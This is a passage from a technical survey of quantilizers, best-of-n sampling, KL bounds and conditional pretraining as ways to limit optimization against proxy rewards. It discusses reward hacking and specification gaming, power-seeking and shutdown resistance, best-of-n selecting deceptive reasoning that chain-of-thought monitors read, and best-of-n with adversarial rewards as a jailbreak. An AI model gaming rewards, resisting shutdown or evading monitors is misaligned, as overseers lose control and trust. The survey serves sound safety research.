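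Carey also considers implicit rewards with a floor but no cap. Suppose a trading program can lose no more than a fixed deposit beyond what its score predicts. A maximizer is then also guaranteed at least the highest available score minus the deposit. The best guarantee comes from either full maximization or pure imitation, depending on the numbers, and never from a quantilizer in between. If the implicit reward has neither a cap nor a floor, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Every other policy produces some output more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. The implicit reward could be very negative for the first output and very positive for the second, in amounts that cancel out in the demonstrations.

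That last case is more realistic than it sounds, because ordinary actions can have very large good or bad consequences through long chains of events, and these roughly cancel on average. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when typical actions have very high or very low expected utility.

The difficulty comes partly from averaging signed errors, which lets hidden benefits cancel out hidden harms. This cannot happen if the designer instead knows that the average absolute difference between the proxy and true utility is at most k. A quantilizer is then again optimal in the worst case, and the designer should use it only if its guaranteed true utility is better than that of doing nothing. But this is a much stronger assumption about the proxy.

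The bound covers only a single choice. When a system quantilizes many steps in a row, the factors of 1/q can multiply. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends the method to Markov decision processes, which model sequential decisions where each action changes the state with some probability. The unknown cost becomes a penalty in the reward function, and an optimal policy need depend only on the current state. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The extension relies on costs being independent across steps, an assumption that a plan spread over many harmless-looking steps would violate.

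### Quantilizing a corrupted reward

Taylor's theorem assumes that the average cost under the reference is known. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes a limit on how many rewards are wrong. In its model, an agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may differ. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the highest possible reading.

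Such errors have to be limited by assumption, because if any observed reward could be wrong in any way, the robot could not tell whether the reading for the shower or the reading for baking a cake was corrupt. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful, meaning that for any level δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more.

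Their quantilizing agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays in it. In the worst case, m of these states are corrupt and worth nothing, and the rest are worth only δ. At least (1 − δ) · N states qualify, so the average true reward is at least

δ · (1 − (m/N) / (1 − δ))

Setting δ = 1 − √(m/N) maximizes the guarantee, which becomes (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best cutoff is about 0.97, and the agent gets at least 0.94 of a possible 1. In the same setting, an ordinary reinforcement learner can lose almost everything, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to allow for the corruption. This is because both commit to one level of observed reward, and the state that provides it may be corrupt.

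These numbers agree with Taylor's bound. At that cutoff, at least 3.2% of the states qualify, so the corrupt 0.1% can make up no more than about 3.2% of the agent's choices.

How well randomization protects an agent depends on what it randomizes over. Everitt and colleagues describe a problem with many actions, where one leads to a good state and all the others lead to a single corrupt state that looks slightly better. Common ways of adding randomness to an agent's actions leave it in the corrupt state nearly all the time, while an agent that picks at random between the two states ends up in the good one half the time. A quantilizer with a uniform distribution over the actions would do as badly as the common methods, since almost every action leads to the corrupt state. The same problem arises with whole policies. If many of them collect their reward from one corrupt state, choosing at random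 among them gives no protection, so the paper's more general agent samples only among policies that draw reward from different states.

### Experiments on specification gaming

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, in each of which the agent could score well on the proxy while failing at what the designer wanted:

| Task | Proxy reward | True utility | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
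| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | Average forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
| Video pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

He sorted the human attempts by proxy reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy.

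The reinforcement learners found the loopholes. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball so that it bounced between the bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers got more true utility than the reinforcement learners in all three tasks.

The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. In the hopping task, the quantilizer trained on the top 1% of attempts clearly beat the imitator, but those trained on larger fractions hardly improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract says quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true for the maximizers but not generally for imitation.

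The pattern is also the reverse of what the theory predicts. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applies only to pinball, because the implicit reward there can only be a penalty. In hopping, the implicit reward is unbounded in both directions. Quantilizers probably succeeded in hopping because leaning forward correlated with hopping well among human players, so the attempts with the most lean were better than average. Quantilizers suit this kind of proxy, since the correlation broke down only when the reinforcement learner leaned much further than people did.

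Carey's quantilizers were also approximations, as he acknowledges. He had samples of human play, not the distribution itself, and the networks imitated the selected attempts imperfectly. The 1/q bound holds for the exact distribution Q, but a network that copies a few selected games can do things that none of them contained. The top 1% would be about 38 attempts at hopping, but only nine at driving and four at pinball. In pinball, a smaller q did not reliably raise the proxy reward, so the experiment hardly tested quantilization there.

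### Power, danger and the cost of sampling

Adam Jermyn's objection in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* starts from the most natural way to build a quantilizer, which is to train a generative model on human text, prompt it for how a good person would carry out a task, draw many answers and keep one of the best. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a good person. It is very unlikely to describe a way to take over the world or to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the reference distribution. Drawing more samples makes both more likely. At first the extra samples add answers from more capable biologists, or from the same biologist on a better day. Eventually they may add answers from something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

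Jermyn adds that the method requires a lot of computing power, because finding an output in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples, while the amount of selection grows only with log(1/q). A thousand samples provide about 10 bits of selection, and each additional bit doubles the number of samples needed. He suspects that training a larger model for longer would be a better use of the computing power.

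One reply to the post argues that a quantilizer should be compared with a maximizer of the same proxy, since it was never supposed to be safer than the generative model it samples from. The comparison should be on tasks where the reference is safe and the designer doesn't need to filter very hard. There, the quantilizer has a bound on its expected cost, unlike the maximizer. The same reply suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid having to generate all the samples each time. It also argues that hazards already present in the training distribution are a more serious problem than the trade-off Jermyn describes.

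Jermyn is right that the guarantee weakens as q falls, but whether that matters depends on how rare success is compared with disaster. Suppose people with a joystick can get a robot to make coffee in half of their attempts. A 0.25-quantilizer over these attempts succeeds every time, provided its proxy scores successful attempts above failed ones, and no accident becomes more than four times as likely. But if people succeed at a task once in a million attempts, reliable success requires a q of about one in a million. A catastrophe that occurs in one in a billion human attempts could then occur in one in a thousand of the quantilizer's. Quantilizers are thus most useful for reliably doing what people manage fairly often, and least useful for the research problems Jermyn has in mind.

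The guarantee can hold even if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit, contrary to another commenter's objection, because only the average harm under the reference distribution has to be finite and known. But the worst outcomes may be so bad that nobody can usefully estimate that average, and Jermyn doubts that useful bounds exist. Taylor's paper describes a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain and might therefore avoid the trade-off. Jermyn could not follow the argument for it, because it seemed to him to lead to the same algorithm.

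When q is too small for sampling, a system has to search for good outputs and needs another way to respect the bound on cost. One proposal is to train the policy against a second network that looks for cost functions on which the policy does far worse than the reference. This only protects against cost functions that a network can learn to find, so it loses the bound's strongest feature, which is that it holds for every cost function. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. This seems too pessimistic for modest values of q, since best-of-n sampling, which many developers already use, is approximately a quantilizer with q near 1/n.

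### A quantilizer as an optimizer with few bits

Some critics argue that quantilization restates an old idea. They claim that a quantilizer is equivalent, for practical purposes, to a perfect optimizer that must specify its strategy in at most log₂(1/q) bits. At q = 1/1,024, that is 10 bits.

Suppose the reference picks strategies at random in a rich language, such as a programming language, so that a strategy with an n-bit description has probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ must then do at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, a fixed pseudorandom generator can produce a list of samples from the reference. A sample from the top 2⁻ⁿ will probably appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ, so its position in the list takes about n bits to write down. An optimizer allowed slightly more than n bits can specify that position and do as well as a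 typical output of the quantilizer. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so the critics conclude that quantilization fails too.

Both halves are plausible up to a constant number of bits, but the conclusion depends on the reference distribution. Nearly all random strategies are useless. A robot that executes random motor commands will twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over such commands needs an astronomically small q to make coffee, and the factor of 1/q is then too large to give any protection. The equivalence looks much better when the reference imitates people. A 0.25-quantilizer then corresponds to an optimizer with two bits, which can only choose among four human-like attempts. The number of bits measures how much the optimizer can choose, not how dangerous the options are.

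### Quantilizers and power-seeking

A system can come into conflict with people without maximizing anything. For example, a system whose goal is to make only a few trillion paperclips may still resist being switched off before it has made them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) generalize this worry in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showing that the tendency to keep options open, which they treat as a form of seeking power, also occurs in agents that don't maximize reward.

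Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example comes from Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and eventually reach either a cherry or an apple. If a utility function ranks death first, swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit gives two new functions that favour survival. An optimal player therefore survives in two-thirds of the ways to assign the same three utilities to the three outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changes to its goal can redirect it in this way. They prove that if each goal that leads to one set of outcomes has n distinct variants that lead to another set, then at least n times as many variants favour the second set as the first.

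The same count applies to a quantilizer if its reference distribution is uniform. With q = 0.5 and three equally likely outcomes, the quantilizer picks the best outcome with probability two-thirds and the second best with probability one-third. Death is then more likely than survival only when it ranks first, which happens in two of the six possible orders, as for a maximizer.

The tendency can disappear with a different reference distribution. If the agent dies 90% of the time under the reference and reaches each fruit 5% of the time, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 dies with probability at least 0.8 under all six orders. In general, a behaviour with reference probability s has probability at most s/q under the quantilizer, so it can become more likely than not only if s is greater than q/2. A 0.01-quantilizer based on people who seize control of resources once in a million decisions would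 do so at most once in ten thousand, whatever its goal. If those people seized control once in a hundred decisions, the same quantilizer could do so every time.

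## Best-of-n sampling and its implicit KL bound

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs independently from the reference distribution, scores each with the proxy reward and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. The method uses no penalty term or training, but n limits how much likelier any output can become and how far the distribution can move from the reference.

### The distribution of the winner

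Give each output a rank u, the share of the reference distribution that scores lower. An output with u = 0.9 beats 90% of what the reference produces. Suppose for now that no two outputs have the same reward and that every single output has a negligible probability. The rank of a random sample is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has a rank below u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

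n · uⁿ⁻¹

An ordinary sample has density 1 at every rank, so this expression is also the ratio of the best-of-n density to the ordinary density at rank u. With n = 100, the ratio is 100 at the top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 1 at about the 95th. At the median it is about 10⁻²⁸, so best-of-100 practically never returns an output near the median.

The maximum ratio of n does not depend on these assumptions. Best-of-n can return an output y only if y is among the n draws. Each draw is y with probability ρ(y), so the chance that at least one of them is y is at most n · ρ(y). This holds for any method of choosing among the draws, even an adversarial one. The quantilizer's cost bound therefore also applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q.

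The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the winner's ranks:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u]

For a random sample, −ln u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the smallest of n such values, and the smallest of n independent exponential variables has mean 1/n. Therefore E[ln u] = −1/n, and

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Both limits apply to each prompt separately, unlike the usual KL budget. They also hold exactly from the first output, because best-of-n has no training run that might stop short of its optimum.

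### Where the formula overstates the distance

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which researchers had long quoted as an equality, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Selection can at most double the probability of 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and grows without limit as n increases.

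The error comes from treating ranks as outputs. An output with reference probability 0.5 occupies half of all the ranks. Best-of-n favours the top of that range over the bottom, and the formula includes this difference even though both ends stand for the same output and the difference doesn't change the model's behaviour.

If no output has a reference probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 100 and δ at one in a million, that is 0.02 nats. Outputs of a hundred tokens or more usually have probabilities far below one in a million, so the formula is practically exact for them. It is less accurate for short factual answers. In tests by Beirami and colleagues on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the formula was clearly too high by n = 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Many published comparisons use the formula to plot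 reward against KL, so they make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

The true divergence can also level off and then rise again. Suppose a model has five possible outputs, and the one with the highest reward has a probability of one in 10,000, while the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the best of the four common outputs, and the KL divergence is about 1.4 nats. It barely changes until n is large enough to find the rare output. At n = 10,000 it is 5.7 nats, and it approaches 9.2 as n grows further. A developer who measured the divergence only up to n = 100 might conclude that more samples would not change it. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate of the divergence, based on the reference probability of the output that best-of-n returns, but in this example the estimate would vary widely depending on whether the samples included the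 rare output.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extends the KL bound to outputs that share a reward and to infinite sets of outputs. The formula is an equality if there are infinitely many outputs, each with its own reward, and the distribution of rewards is continuous and strictly increasing. The same approach gives upper limits for other measures of distance:

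| Measure | Upper limit | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 1.40 | 3.62 |
| Forward KL | n − 1 − ln n | 6.70 | 94.4 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (n − 1)² / (2n − 1) | 4.26 | 49.3 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.697 | 0.945 |
| Hellinger distance | 2(√n − 1)² / (n + 1) | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | ln [n² / (2n − 1)] | 1.66 | 3.92 |

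Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs. Its value of 0.945 means that some behaviour, in this case scoring in the top 4.5%, can go from rare to nearly certain even at a KL divergence of 3.6 nats. The forward KL is much larger than the ordinary KL because best-of-n almost stops producing outputs from the lower half of the ranking. If rewards are bounded, there is a limit to how far the tilted distribution can reduce the probability of these outputs.

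Rényi divergences are a family of measures with an adjustable order α. Mroueh's upper bound for order α is ln [n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)] / (α − 1). It approaches the KL formula, which gives the average guarantee, as α approaches 1. As α grows, it approaches ln n, the logarithm of the maximum density ratio, which gives the worst-case guarantee.

### Best-of-n and the quantilizer

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same maximum density ratio as best-of-n, but it only returns samples from the top 1/n of the reference distribution. Best-of-n returns a lower-ranked sample whenever all n draws miss that top fraction, which happens with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for all but the smallest n. Best-of-n therefore stays closer to the reference, with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats for n = 100, compared with 4.6 for the quantilizer.

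The table applies both methods to the ten plans for raising a share price from the previous section.

| Plan | Proxy reward | Reference ρ | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge the accounts | 30 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Spread a false takeover rumour | 20 | 0.009 | 0.086 | 0.09 |
| Launch a new product | 12 | 0.04 | 0.306 | 0.4 |
| Sell a loss-making division | 10 | 0.1 | 0.402 | 0.5 |
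| Buy back shares | 8 | 0.2 | 0.079 | 0 |
| Cut costs | 8 | 0.3 | 0.118 | 0 |
| The other four plans | 0 to 5 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| Average proxy reward | | 6.8 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 1.21 | 1.96 |

Both methods make forgery about ten times as likely. Best-of-10 gets less proxy reward than the quantilizer, which gets the most possible for any policy with the same maximum ratio. Subtracting the hidden costs used earlier leaves a true utility of 9.4 for best-of-10 and 10.0 for the quantilizer. The KL divergence of best-of-10 is below the 1.40 nats that the formula gives because a few of the plans are common.

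Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a method they call rewind-and-repeat, which draws outputs until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a fraction q of the reference's outputs reach the threshold, this is exactly a quantilizer. They judge both methods by win rate, the chance that an output scores higher than a fresh sample from the reference, with ties counting as half a win. Best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the fresh sample has at least a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best of all n + 1 samples. The quantilizer wins 1 − q/2 of the time.

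When each method can make an output at most 100 times likelier than the pretrained model does, the win rates are 99.0% for best-of-n and 99.5% for the quantilizer. The order reverses if both have a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, because the quantilizer then has q = 1/37 and wins 98.7% of the time. Best-of-n therefore makes the better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, as Beirami and colleagues conclude. But at that divergence the quantilizer makes no output more than 37 times likelier, while best-of-n still allows a factor of 100. For someone who worries about rare disasters, the quantilizer's slightly lower win rate is probably worth accepting.

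A system can also approximate a quantilizer with a fixed number of draws. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) draw N outputs and return one at random from the top N/M. With 1,000 draws and M = 100, the system picks from the top ten. No output becomes more than M times as likely as it was under the original model, however large N is. Extra draws therefore make the ranking more accurate without loosening this guarantee, whereas in best-of-n one number controls both. Sriraman and Block derive the rule by replacing the KL penalty with one that applies only to the part of the density ratio above M. If the penalty's weight is at least the highest possible reward, exceeding M never improves the objective, and the optimum is the quantilizer with q = 1/M.

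### Best-of-n and the tilted distribution

The tilted distribution weights outputs by the size of their rewards. The weight in best-of-n, n · uⁿ⁻¹, depends only on rank, so an error in the size of a reward affects best-of-n only if it changes the order of the outputs. If the proxy's score for forged accounts rose from 30 to 3,000 without changing that order, best-of-10 would behave exactly as before, while the tilted distribution would put almost all its probability on forgery at any moderate β.

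Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. Win rate is the average rank of the outputs, so this is the problem from the section on KL penalties with rank in place of reward. The solution is a tilted distribution with density ratio

exp(c · u) / Z

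where the constant c sets the distance. Best-of-n nearly matches it. At n = 2, best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time, and the optimum with the same KL divergence wins 67.6%. This is the largest gap for any n. By n = 100 it is negligible. The calculation assumes continuous rewards, which is reasonable for long, varied outputs.

Gui and colleagues call best-of-n "essentially optimal" on this basis. The claim suits rewards learned from pairwise comparisons, which mainly record which of two answers people prefer. It doesn't hold for average reward, where the ordinary tilted distribution is optimal and can score much higher. A small example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) has three outputs with reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.82. Best-of-5 has an average reward of 0.28 at a KL divergence of 0.6 nats, while the tilted distribution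 with the same divergence averages 0.37. The tilted distribution returns the top output 41% of the time instead of 23%, which raises the highest density ratio from 4.5 to 8.2 and so gives a weaker worst-case limit.

Mroueh bounds the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution when the reward has a known range. However, the bound grows exponentially with that range divided by β, so it is too loose to be useful at the small values of β that engineers use. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the limit of the per-token divergence between the two distributions for long outputs in which each token depends on earlier ones.

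Soft best-of-n connects the two methods directly. It draws n outputs but then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. When β is very large, every draw has an equal chance and the result is the reference distribution. If β stays fixed and n grows, the result approaches the tilted distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n is at most

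sinh²(1/(2β)) / n

About 140 draws guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 this takes about 550,000 draws. The 1/n rate is the best possible in general.

With too few draws, soft best-of-n misses the tilted distribution in a safe direction. An output's density ratio depends on its own weight and those of the other n − 1 draws, and for rewards with range R it can be no higher than

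n · exp(R/β) / (exp(R/β) + n − 1)

This is at most n and at most exp(R/β), so the method keeps the limits from both selection and tilting without any training. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) also provides an upper bound on soft best-of-n's KL divergence that developers can estimate from samples to monitor the average distance.

### The price of distance

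Solving the KL formula for n shows that, except at small n, best-of-n needs about exp(KL + 1) samples to reach a given divergence. Ziegler and colleagues let their sentiment models move 10 nats from the reference. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per continuation to move that far. At 20 nats, the level above which one group of researchers discarded their reinforcement learning runs, it would need more than a billion.

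The return on all this sampling also falls. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 samples is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Mroueh shows why. When the reward's tails under the reference are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method of any kind can raise the average reward by more than

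σ · √(2 · KL)

For the same three values of n, this limit is 1.7, 2.7 and 3.4 standard deviations, so best-of-n comes close to it. The result also helps explain the square-root pattern in early RLHF experiments, which Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account did not explain. No algorithm could exceed the limit, though it would be higher if the reward distribution had heavier tails.

The sampling required therefore limits how far best-of-n moves from the reference in practice. A reinforcement learning run left going overnight may move the model much further than intended, because each update builds on the previous ones. Best-of-n starts from the reference every time and needs more samples per prompt to move further. Other ways of selecting whole outputs can't avoid this extra sampling in general. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which any method that only draws and scores samples needs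 about M draws, up to logarithmic factors, to compete with a policy whose density ratio reaches M.

How closely best-of-n sampling keeps a model to its pretrained distribution depends on the measure used. Ten times as much computing power adds only 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, but it multiplies the maximum density ratio by ten. The KL divergence is the relevant measure for common behaviours, but the probability of a rare disaster can grow in direct proportion to the computing budget.

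### Selecting block by block

The implicit KL bound depends on selecting among complete outputs. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) introduced a method that selects while the text is being written. The model drafts n versions of the next block of tokens, a scorer picks the highest-scoring one, and the model continues from there. Because the scorer has to rate unfinished text, developers train it to predict the reward of the eventual output. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection reaches similar rewards with about a tenth as many drafts.

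Each choice can multiply the probability of a block by up to n, and the factors compound. With k blocks, the limits become

density ratio ≤ nᵏ

KL ≤ k · [ln n − (n − 1)/n]

For a 100-token output, best-of-4 on whole outputs generates 400 tokens, has a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats, and makes no output more than four times as likely. Choosing the best of four drafts for each ten-token block also generates 400 tokens, but it raises the limit on KL to 6.4 nats and the limit on the density ratio to about a million. Best-of-n on whole outputs would need about a million drafts to allow the same ratio.

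*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses an extreme case in which tokens are independent and an output's reward is the average of its tokens' rewards. Suppose each token is good with probability one half, and we want a sequence of 100 tokens to have at least 75% good ones. Only about one in 3.5 million random sequences does, so selecting among whole sequences takes millions of draws. Choosing the better of two candidates for each token achieves 75% on average, whatever the sequence's length. For 100 tokens, this produces a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference model and takes twice the compute of ordinary sampling. Real tokens are not independent and real rewards are not simple averages over tokens, but the example shows that selecting at every step can move a model far from its reference with little compute.

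The scorer still has to run at every block, which can take a lot of compute, and scoring unfinished text adds another source of error. But neither the compute nor the error grows exponentially with the KL divergence. A developer who relies on the compute needed for sampling to keep a system near its reference distribution should therefore check how often the system selects among candidates as well as how many it draws.

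### What selection leaves unchanged

Best-of-n selects among a model's outputs without changing its weights, so a developer who turns selection off gets the reference distribution back exactly. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that when people's preferences change, developers need to update only the reward model. This is no longer true if they train a model to imitate the selected outputs, because the preferences are then in that model's weights.

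Best-of-n also preserves traits unrelated to the reward. Among outputs with the same score, it keeps the reference model's proportions exactly. The tilted distribution does too, but training may not reach it. Gui and colleagues compared best-of-n with methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a small language model, Pythia-2.8b, on dialogue and summarization. Best-of-n achieved a high win rate with little change in answer length, while some of the trained models with comparable win rates wrote answers nearly twice as long. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences well, so an engineer watching only that number could have missed them. Best-of-n does not require estimating the divergence, so there is no estimation error for an optimizer to exploit.

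The same applies to the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, which safety researchers read for signs of bad intentions. Reinforcement learning can change how a model reasons, including in ways that make the reasoning look better to a grader. Under best-of-n on whole outputs, the reference model writes all of the reasoning before any of it is scored, and the scores are never used to update the model.

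Best-of-n sampling can still select reasoning that is unrepresentative of the reference model. If deceptive reasoning tends to produce answers that score well, selection will favour it, even if the scorer evaluates only the answers. If the reference model reasons deceptively once in 100,000 outputs, best-of-100 could return such an output up to once in 1,000. That output would still be an ordinary sample from the reference model, so a monitor that recognizes deception in the model's other samples should be able to recognize it here.

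The limit of n on the density ratio also covers only the developer's own selection. Beirami and colleagues warn that best-of-n with an adversarial reward is an effective way to jailbreak a model. An attacker who can sample freely draws many answers and keeps the most harmful one. If the deployed system already uses best-of-100 and the attacker draws 1,000 of its answers, the combined limit is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000.

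## Conditional pretraining on reward tokens

KL-penalized training, quantilization and best-of-n sampling change which outputs a pretrained model produces. Conditional training happens earlier, while the model is still learning to predict text.

### Labels, tasks and results

The standard version comes from *Pretraining language models with human preferences* (2023). The researchers split every training document into segments (sentences for prose, lines for code) and scored each one. They put a special "good" token in front of segments that met a threshold and a "bad" token in front of the others. The model trained on everything with the usual next-token objective. To generate text, the researchers supplied the "good" token and sampled what followed. Labelling segments worked much better than labelling whole documents, probably because one offensive sentence is weak evidence about the rest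 of a page.

The paper had three tasks, each with its own scorer. For toxicity, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was offensive. For privacy, a detector counted names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. For code, a program counted violations of PEP 8, the style guide for Python. In the last two tasks, a segment was good only if its count was zero. The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

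The researchers compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways to use the scores:

| Objective | Use of the scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Labels segments and trains on all of them | Much less bad content in all three tasks, at little cost in language ability |
| Filtering | Drops documents with low average scores and repeats the rest | Best or second best at reducing bad content, but the largest loss of general ability in the privacy and code tasks |
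| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of tokens in bad segments | Much less toxicity, little change in the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | Weights each segment by the exponential of its reward | Slight reduction in bad content, clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but compares the reward with a prediction of it | Similar to reward-weighted regression |

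Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of samples from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the score was still falling when training ended. The main measure of general ability was the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. By this measure, conditional training was the only method that offered one of the best trade-offs in every task. It also slightly beat ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage. It did worse on programming problems, where filtering and both regression methods matched or beat it, and its text was somewhat less varied.

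In a further test, another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke bad replies, using its most successful prompts from each round as examples for the next. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still gave far fewer toxic or privacy-violating replies than the ordinary ones. But their scores got worse with every round and had not levelled off.

The paper's main argument is that labels should be present from the start of training. To test this, the researchers took ordinary models halfway or nine-tenths of the way through training and added labels only for the remainder. In the privacy task, the model trained with labels throughout leaked 0.0013 items per character, compared with 0.0018 with labels for the last half and 0.0023 with what appears to be labels for the last tenth. The prompt-writing model needed ten rounds to make the model trained with labels throughout leak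 as much as a fine-tuned one did after one round.

This comparison mixes timing with quantity, because a model that gets labels earlier also gets more of them. Models that got labels later also had to learn two new tokens, and their performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million training tokens, a third of the shorter run. So the results support using many labels more clearly than using them early. They also don't show that conditional training beats RLHF, because the researchers left out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when they could not make it competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

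### A perfectly learned label is a quantilizer

Suppose a model has learned the labelled text perfectly. Let ρ(y) be the probability of output y in that text, t the threshold, and q the share of text with a reward of at least t. By Bayes' rule, the distribution after the "good" token is

P(y | good) = P(good | y) · ρ(y) / P(good)

P(good | y) is 1 if r(y) ≥ t and 0 otherwise, and P(good) is q. Therefore

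P(y | good) = ρ(y) / q, if r(y) ≥ t

P(y | good) = 0, otherwise

This is exactly a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q. It has the same limit of 1/q on the density ratio, and its KL divergence from ρ is ln(1/q). In the example with ten plans for raising a share price, four plans count as good at a threshold of 10, and their total probability is 0.15. The model then forges accounts 0.67% of the time instead of 0.1%. Its average proxy reward rises from 6.8 to 11.3, and its true utility, after subtracting the hidden costs, is 10.0.

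Korbak treats conditional training as another form of the Bayesian update behind KL-penalized training. A binary label is all-or-nothing evidence, so outputs below the threshold get zero probability instead of only becoming less likely.

If 90% of the text is good, no output becomes more than 1.11 times as likely, and the KL divergence is 0.11 nats. Conditional training can thus remove a common fault while barely changing the model's output distribution. But it selects only for passing the threshold, so a model asked for good code will write code as good as the average passing example, unless the developer reserves the label for a smaller and better share of the text.

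The value of q also depends on the prompt, because conditional training uses the same cutoff for every prompt, whereas an ordinary quantilizer fixes q and lets the cutoff vary. After a recipe for soup, nearly every continuation is inoffensive, so the "good" token changes almost nothing. After the opening of a racist rant, perhaps 2% of continuations are inoffensive, and the token can make them 50 times as likely. The method therefore has the most effect where the prior is worst, which is convenient. But a developer who knows only that 90% of the training text is good cannot guarantee that the token raises probabilities by at most a factor of 1.11 on every prompt.

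The limits also multiply across segments. If 90% of possible next lines are good at each point in a program, requiring 20 good lines in a row allows a density ratio of up to (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.

### Wrong labels, imperfect learning and missing labels

Real scorers make mistakes. Suppose 10% of the training text is harmful, and the scorer approves 95% of the harmless text and 5% of the harmful text. The share of text with the "good" label is then

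0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.86

Text labeled "good" makes up 0.86 of the training data, and harmful text with that label makes up 0.005, so about 0.6% (0.005/0.86) of what the model produces after the "good" token is harmful. With perfect labels, none would be. This figure is an average across kinds of harm, and some kinds can become more common. If politely worded scams make up 0.1% of the training data and the scorer approves all of them, they become 16% more common after the "good" token, even though harmful text as a whole becomes 17 times rarer.

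The limit on the density ratio still holds when the scorer makes these mistakes. If a(y) is the chance that the scorer approves y, the distribution after the "good" token is ρ(y) · a(y) / q, where q is now the share of outputs from ρ that the scorer approves. Since a(y) is at most 1, no output can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under ρ, however wrong its score is. But the distribution is no longer the best one for the true reward.

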